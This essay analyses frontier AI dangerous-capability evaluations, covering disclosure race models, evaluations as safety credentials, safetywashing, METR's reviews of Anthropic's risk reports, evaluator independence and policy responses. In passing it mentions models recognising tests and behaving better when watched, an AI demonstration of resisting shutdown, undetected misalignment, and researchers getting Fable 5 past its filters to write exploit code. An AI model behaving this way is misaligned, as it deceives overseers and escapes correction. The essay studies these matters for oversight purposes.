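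The model shows how information about capability affects competition. Its most important omission is that nobody learns anything about the danger itself, because each side already knows exactly how much risk a given level of safety removes. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the situation is never riskier when developers know nobody's capability than when each knows its own. Taken literally, this counts against running evaluations at all, but a real developer that didn't test its models wouldn't know which safeguards it needed.

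### What a warning tells a rival

The race models above assume that the information is shared. Ding asks why a developer would publish a warning that might spur on a competitor, and what the competitor should conclude from it.

In Ding's model, a developer that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability decides whether to publish a warning, which lets defenders protect themselves. The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't reveal how advanced the developer's research is, so a rival has to guess that before deciding whether to speed up. The confirmed danger makes speeding up less attractive, but the possibility that the developer has made a valuable advance has the opposite effect.

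In an example Ding gives with invented numbers, one evaluation in five finds something dangerous, and 70% of those findings come from developers that have made a valuable advance. A rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the chance of an advance is at least 60%. If developers had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would speed up after each one. When publication is voluntary, advanced developers keep quiet more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. Only 18% of advanced developers with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others. A warning then implies exactly a 60% chance of an advance, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory one.

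Ding also proves that when a developer's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident, its warnings reduce the overall risk, even though rivals sometimes speed up in response. The developer would suffer from the accident too, so it would stay silent if it expected rivals speeding up to add more danger than the defenders removed.

The proof fails if a developer gets other rewards for warning, and Ding lists publicity as one. In the example, raising the developer's total reward from 4 to 7 makes the rival speed up every time, and accident risk rises slightly instead of falling slightly. A developer that expects good publicity has a reason to warn even when the warning does more to hurry its rivals than to help defenders. It therefore matters whether Anthropic profited from announcing Mythos, even if the warning was entirely true.

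When the developer can tell defenders confidentially, some advanced developers do so, and in one version of the example the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. This assumes that the private reports don't leak and that the rival isn't among the defenders who get them. The second condition can be hard to meet. Project Glasswing's launch partners, for example, included Google and Microsoft.

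The model also leaves out the coding scores for Mythos Preview that Anthropic published with its warning in April. Because of those scores, rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone.

Unlike Ding's rival, who believes the warning, the rivals in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* may doubt it. Two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that wants its competitor to slow down has a motive to exaggerate, so the competitor may suspect manipulation. Each lab also fears losing its place in the race. Both can end up waiting for stronger evidence than they should, in which case even a compelling warning fails to make them act together. A lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence makes this worse by giving its competitor a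 reason to distrust whatever it shares.

According to this model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. But a rival close enough to check the evidence is also close enough to compete, and in a decisive race, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect both sides to cut safety at that point. Tests by an external evaluator might help, since they could make a warning believable to a rival that is still far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute did something like this when it published its own results on Mythos.

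### Openness and mutual restraint

Knowing each other's positions can also help two rival developers hold back. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the other's choice. Real developers can change course, and one may slow down if it can see that its rival has.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and once the more capable firm moves ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leading firm will pause at some point past the safe level until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, depending on what each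 firm expects the other to do.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops an ability and when its rival can see it. A firm that abandons restraint can use the delay to build a lead before its rival responds, so a longer delay makes abandoning restraint more tempting. Published evaluations of unreleased models would shorten the delay.

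This benefit depends on developers wanting to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing the frontier, or slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Statements of support are easy to make, but these make mutual restraint more plausible than it was when Armstrong and colleagues wrote.

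*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a stronger claim for openness. In its illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing, and each would face the whole risk created by its own research.

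The 75% is an assumption that Gan borrows from a published scenario, and "findings" here means the research itself, which every lab could then build on. A published evaluation score, by contrast, shows rivals that they are behind without giving them the means to catch up, so the contest continues. Gan also points out that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use whatever the labs publish. The argument supports sharing discoveries under ideal conditions, but it offers little support for publishing scores.

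### Reactions to Mythos

In an interview, Altman called the April announcement "fear-based marketing". That is the suspicion described in the early-warning model, though he also had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's achievement. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving vetted security professionals access to its models.

OpenAI had run that programme since February, so it didn't copy the idea from Project Glasswing. Expanding it might have been a competitive move, a precaution or both. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, an analyst would need to compare OpenAI's plans for computing power and releases from before April 7 with what it did next. The analyst would also have to separate faster work on new models from wider access for defenders, which may reduce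 the danger.

Moonshot had known about Mythos for six months when it chose to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rather than race to match Anthropic's score. But it had other reasons to limit the model, and the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Governments have shown more interest in controlling such models than in advertising plans to build them. In June, America banned foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and China has proposed export restrictions on AI hacking tools. Neither measure shows that a published evaluation made a state develop cyberweapons faster. The American ban may itself have been informative, as the missing physicists were in 1940, because it showed other countries how seriously Washington took the models.

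A military or intelligence agency that started a programme because of Mythos would probably keep its reasons secret, so the lack of a public reaction is weak evidence that no agency reacted. Such agencies can also learn by spying. Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. Spying also made published research more useful. The Soviets noticed the American paper on neptunium only three years after it appeared, when their spies' reports drew attention to plutonium.

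A published score could show a state which company's AI model is worth stealing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of games in which people play out a future AI race, found that players in every game commonly stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that the victims often discovered the theft only late in the game. Players in a game risk less than real governments do, however. The score itself would only help a state choose a target, and the state would still have to steal the model to gain its capabilities.

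## Evaluations as evidence that a model is safe to deploy

A high score on a dangerous capability evaluation can show a rival or a spy agency which model is worth copying, but a low score is more useful to the developer, which can cite it as a reason to release the model. If the evaluation missed a dangerous capability, the release is more dangerous than it looks, and the low score has reassured the people who might have objected.

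Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers came to rely on low scores, arguing that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, said companies implicitly argued that a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

### How a test becomes a credential

A test turns into a credential in a few steps. Evaluators test a model and don't find that it has crossed a capability threshold. The developer reports this in the system card and names any outside organisation that took part. Customers, journalists and officials, few of whom read about the tests, then hear that independent experts checked the model and that the company released it responsibly. Even if all of this is true, they can wrongly conclude that the model lacks a capability because the test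 did not find it.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows how wide that gap can be. METR (2026) published a summary on June 9, the day Anthropic released the model. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't establish the limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, but someone who hears only that METR tested the model and wasn't alarmed won't know that the tests alone couldn't support the conclusion.

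Chance alone can hide an ability. Suppose a model completes some dangerous task in one attempt out of 200. Evaluators who try 100 times have a 61% chance of seeing no success at all, while a user who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one. More generally, evaluators who see no success in *n* independent attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

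which is 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100.

Even those figures hold only if attackers use the same prompts and tools as the evaluators. Attackers have months after release to find better ones, which can bring out far more ability, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities and shouldn't be the main way to ensure that AI is safe.

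*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers who base a safety case on evaluations should state and justify their assumptions. For a bioweapons test, a developer might have to defend the assumptions that its staff had thought of the likely routes to a weapon, that the harmless substitute tasks were about as hard as the real ones, and that its elicitation was as good as an attacker's. Readers could then dispute each assumption, which they can't do if the developer says only that the model is below a threshold.

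The developer usually also sets the threshold and can change it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change may make a threshold clearer or stricter, but "below the threshold" may mean different things in documents published a few months apart.

### When safety depends on safeguards

The argument from inability stops working once models do well on the tests. Transformer gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. Chan said that developers would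 then have to claim that a model can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard".

Anthropic treats Claude Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern basic biological and chemical weapons. It therefore can't justify the release by saying that the model knows too little to help with such weapons. It has to rely instead on its filters and its security against theft. The capability evaluation now helps Anthropic choose the safeguards, but other tests have to show that the safeguards work. In a control evaluation, for example, people assume that the AI is hostile and look for ways it could defeat the safety measures.

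People can make the same mistaken inference about safeguards. For example, outside hackers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but this didn't show that none existed. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can at least repair a filter after release, but Moonshot can't do this for downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Arguments about safeguards are also much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims to show that misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. A later claim is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

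This is much easier to criticise than a statement that a model passed. But tests can't settle most of these claims, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* uses the warning example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed its cars to run cleanly in the laboratory. But a model could learn to behave better during tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to.

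### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety case

METR examined this part of the risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low in July, though only as a best guess. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

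The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, even though the safety case made many claims about alignment and monitoring. Their verdict is therefore a poor guide to later models, because an improvement in capabilities removes the main reason for it.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak, and it gave some weight to the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident.

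In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that if it had only had the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

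Months of uneventful use are good evidence that a model isn't very dangerous, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6. If the model had been dangerous, the public would have found out from the harm it did. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that the company had good enough evidence in February.

METR now has doubts about judging models one release at a time, and in its June progress report (METR, 2026) it considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising. These would also be harder to use as credentials, since they wouldn't be tied to a particular product or timed to its launch.

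### Safetywashing

Developers can also exaggerate safety by choosing what to count as a safety result. Safetywashing means presenting gains in general ability, or mere testing, as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated the first kind by checking whether more capable models scored higher on safety benchmarks.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 general capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Model *i*'s capability score is

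Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where each *z* is a rescaled benchmark score and each *w* is its weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two sets of scores using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how each set ranks the models. Without ties, it is

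ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. In this invented example, 5 is the most capable or the safest of five models.

| Model | General ability | Helpfulness test | Weapons-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

General ability correlates at 0.9 with the helpfulness test and at −0.9 with the weapons-knowledge test, on which a model counts as safer if it knows less.

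Ren and colleagues found that scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with general capabilities, at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, compared with an average correlation of 67.5% among the general benchmarks themselves. Scores on the two alignment tests were also closely related to the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as a safety achievement. Not every safety benchmark had this problem, but Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones did, and recommended that the makers of new benchmarks report the correlation with general capabilities.

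For knowledge related to weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models knew more. A developer can't safetywash this test by training a bigger model, since the bigger model will look more dangerous. But the result also suggests that a model that shows little of this knowledge is often just weak in general. The developer may present that weakness as safety, and the apparent safety may then disappear with the next model.

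These results come from 2024, when models were much weaker. A correlation across many models also can't show what a developer could achieve by deliberately removing part of an ability from one model, as Moonshot later did with hacking. Ren and colleagues didn't study the other kind of safetywashing, in which a company presents the testing itself as an achievement, which it can do whatever the scores are.

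Later work has tried to separate what makes a model dangerous from what makes it capable. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, take up the safetywashing finding and propose measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm. They recommend comparing people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the ratio

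U = performance with the model / performance without it

A very capable model could have a ratio near 1 if people could already do the task with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that some had samples that were too small and some had no control group.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a statistical way to avoid concluding that an effect is absent because a study didn't find it. A study may find no significant difference between people with and without a model simply because it had too few participants. They want researchers to decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying, for example a fivefold improvement, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A developer that wants to claim safety would then need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an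 effect larger than a set limit.

Such studies can take months, and new models arrive much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating the uplift of minor new versions from their benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be practical, but it would again make the safety estimate depend heavily on general ability.

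### The case against evaluation regimes

Some critics object to evaluation regimes altogether, so a better test would not satisfy them. In March 2026, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, published *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. The adviser considers evaluations harmful and thinks people worried about human extinction should stop funding them.

The adviser first objects that evaluations prevent nothing unless binding rules require someone to act on them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had explained how it expected its work to reduce risk, assuming that regulations would require outside audits and action after worrying results. The adviser answers that no such regulations existed, and that evaluations were drawing attention and money away from the effort to pass them.

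One commenter replied that several laws exist, including in California, New York and the European Union, and that evaluators had often helped to get them passed. That answers the claim that there are no rules, but a law can require a developer to describe its tests without requiring it to stop when they go badly. Other commenters thought the adviser had the order wrong, because legislators find it hard to write a rule that nobody knows how to carry out. If evaluators work out the methods first, a law need only require developers to cooperate with them.

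This is a good reason to develop evaluations, but not to assume they are ready. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful models would try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. She worries that people are talking about verification and auditing too early, and wants more evidence about risk made public so that standards can develop. Legislators who made today's methods a condition of release might write a weak credential into law.

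It is harder to judge whether evaluations have drawn effort away from campaigning. One commenter thought the money spent on METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade, which the adviser cites for its demonstration of AI systems resisting shutdown. Another couldn't see how evaluations took anything away from the effort to regulate. Neither offered figures on what the staff and donors would otherwise have supported.

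### Who has to prove what

Second, the adviser argues that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree about almost everything else. Given this, the adviser says, companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone before they are allowed to continue it. Instead, they carry on until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous.

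The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. A company can then release its model if the rule allows release unless someone proves the model dangerous, but not if the company must first prove it safe. Since current tests often can't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous, the choice of rule may affect more releases than any improvement in the tests. The AI Security Institute warns that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'".

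But evaluators didn't create the first of these rules. As one commenter pointed out, companies can generally sell a new technology unless the public persuades legislators to restrict it. Without METR or Apollo, developers could still release their models, and the public would know less about them. The commenter compared AI with medicines, which American companies could once sell without proving that they worked. In 1962, after a disaster caused a public outcry, the government gave the Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers, but the government had earlier regulation to build on.

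The charge is more convincing if evaluations make officials feel that someone has the problem under control. The adviser says that, in their experience, people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. Another commenter worried that an official who is accurately told by an evaluator that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe may relax, and later regret not having prepared for the next model. Neither cites a survey or experiment, so it is hard to know how common this is. A test that finds a serious danger has the opposite effect, as the reaction to Mythos Preview showed.

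METR's reviews also work differently from the tests the adviser attacks. Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether Anthropic had proved its case, and concluded that it hadn't done so with confidence. They could criticise the company without having to prove that its models were dangerous. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators verify or refute the developer's own safety claims. This puts more of the burden of proof on the company, but Anthropic could continue to sell the models however weak its reviewers found the report.

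### Independence

The third charge is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Developers decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they must keep secret. The adviser says insiders told of being unable to criticise companies publicly because they would lose access. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight". Non-disclosure agreements had left METR without formal permission to warn anyone about what it found.

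The adviser also points out how often people move between evaluators and developers. Barnes used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, and several leaders of the AI Security Institute came from the same companies. A commenter replied that financial regulators also recruit from Wall Street because few other people understand the work, and that critics should look at what evaluators do instead of whom they know. Another thought the ties mattered even if nobody acted dishonestly, since people in the same social circle tend to share blind spots.

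Financial auditing is a useful comparison because companies normally pay the accountants who check their books. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR wouldn't meet the legal standard of independence for auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

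METR takes no cash from the big AI companies, which gives it an advantage over auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. But auditors have protections that METR lacks. A listed company has to have an audit, so if it drops a difficult auditor, it must hire another. Accounting standards also let outsiders judge whether an auditor did the job properly. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

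The clearest evidence against the charge is that METR publishes criticism that Anthropic presumably doesn't welcome. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to the wording and methodology but didn't change their conclusions. However, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in each of these reviews, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if it told the public that a profitable model posed a high risk.

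### Access and time

A fully independent evaluator could still produce a misleading credential if it had too little time. Testers get only days with some models, and Axios reported in July 2026 that they often have to share a single connection to the model with others. They soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests. Harder tests also cost more to build and run. The head of one evaluation company, EquiStamp, said that properly testing whether a model can find unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

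A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a test never raises a false alarm but misses the ability 40% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the evaluators have less time and miss the ability 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 17%. These figures are invented. In both cases, the developer could write in its system card that outside experts had tested the model and not found the ability.

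Giving evaluators more days before release wouldn't solve the problem if they still see the model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo argues that such a test couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem behind it arose much earlier in development. Testing only the model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

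Anthropic has begun to let evaluators in earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, the company announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six people will work there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. For the reviews it published in November, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

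This is a large improvement on non-disclosure agreements that kept evaluators from warning anyone. It also makes the credential more impressive, so the public has more to lose if the evaluators have little influence. Six people can't watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does. Apollo, which supports the idea, warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

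Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, though no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria say evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an unfavourable report could cost it sales as well as the contract.

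## Decisions that evaluation results have changed

Even an outside evaluator with good access and no conflicts of interest achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the findings. A developer can add safeguards before selling a model, legislators can write rules, and network operators can fix flaws before attackers find them. A result can also change the mind of someone who thought the danger was years away. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical of evaluations, think evaluations can give people in a policy debate a shared reference point and help build support for restrictions.

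The table lists the clearest cases so far in which a decision about AI models followed a test result, though people might have made some of these decisions anyway.

| Date | Result | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 advised novices on biological weapons better than earlier models | Release with stronger filters and security | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent might help a novice do severe biological harm | Release with extra safeguards | OpenAI |
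| April 2026 | Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than its predecessor | No public release | Anthropic |
| May and June 2026 | The same result, among others | Testing agreements with developers, then a voluntary review scheme | US government |
| June 2026 | Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls, which took the model off sale for nearly three weeks | US government |

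### Biological safeguards in 2025

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under a basic set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the stricter ASL-3 once a model reached the policy's threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 if Anthropic couldn't yet say that a model was well below that threshold.

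Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these protections. In a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in internal tests the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the filters the company added to check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers, so a thief would need a long time to copy the very large weight files and would be easier to catch.

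Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that it hadn't. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already begun preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, because it thought a model in the near future might. A slightly lower score for Opus 4 would therefore probably not have changed the launch. But without tests on successive models, Anthropic would have had little idea when it would need the protections.

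OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this but chose the classification as a precaution.

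The scores alone can't explain the decision. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that the product did about as well on OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not put in that class. OpenAI also had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on a version that didn't refuse harmful requests, then rate how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says these ratings were part of the assessment for release, and they may have mattered more than the automated tests.

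OpenAI then treated GPT-5 the same way, and the *GPT-5* system card gives almost the same explanation. By 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, OpenAI was treating even an Instant model as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Once a developer puts these safeguards on every new model by default, another high score changes very little. The tests were most useful when OpenAI first had to decide whether a product needed the safeguards.

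### What the American government did

Anthropic voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave the exploit tests as a main reason. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* also lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind among the models released only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

The Trump administration is a harder test of whether evaluation results can change decisions, because it had spent its first year dismantling Biden-era policy, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In May 2026, however, the government announced that a task force from several agencies would assess models for national-security risks before release, and leading developers agreed to submit their models. *US to evaluate upcoming models* calls this a sharp reversal and reports that the White House also opposed giving 70 more organisations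 access to Mythos Preview.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of AI models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence. An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

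The timing suggests that Mythos strongly influenced the order. At the end of June, Anthropic said it had worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind it, so the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. But the government had already been testing Anthropic's models by agreement for nearly two years, and GPT-5.5 would have raised many of the same worries. The administration would probably have adopted something similar by the autumn, when AI-assisted attacks rose. If so, the Mythos results led it to act a few months sooner.

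Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. It was acting on a test in which Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees use the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

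Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later gave other models the same task, and all eight that it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the researchers had shown that users could get past a filter, but not that doing so gave them access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government hadn't made the letter public. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

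Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the filter, and the controls ended on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

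The government would almost certainly not have imposed the controls that week without Amazon's report, so this test had a larger counterfactual effect than any other in the table. It's much less clear that the controls made anyone safer. Customers lost access to the model, as did the security teams using Mythos 5, while attackers could get the same help from other models. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first of these.

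### Has an outside evaluation ever stopped a model?

In March 2026, a ControlAI adviser wrote in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that, as far as they knew, no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment" because of an outside evaluation.

The public record up to that date supports the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent with safeguards they chose themselves. In the post on external testing, one of OpenAI's most concrete examples of outside influence is gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might do with it. Outside assessors recommended changes to the method, and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. The changes improved the test, but OpenAI doesn't say that they affected the release.

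It can be hard to tell whether an evaluation result affected a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't secretly work against their developer. After reading the argument, the company's safety framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

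Some cases may also be secret. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has to approve what they publish about unreleased models, so the public might never hear of a short delay that followed a private warning. But outside assessors seldom have enough time with a model to find something that would cause a major delay. For GPT-5, the longest pre-release access any of them had was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

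Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its own tests, so the case isn't a counterexample. A company can reverse such a decision at any time, and its rivals don't have to follow it. While the decision lasts, though, it protects the public from the model as well as a government block would.

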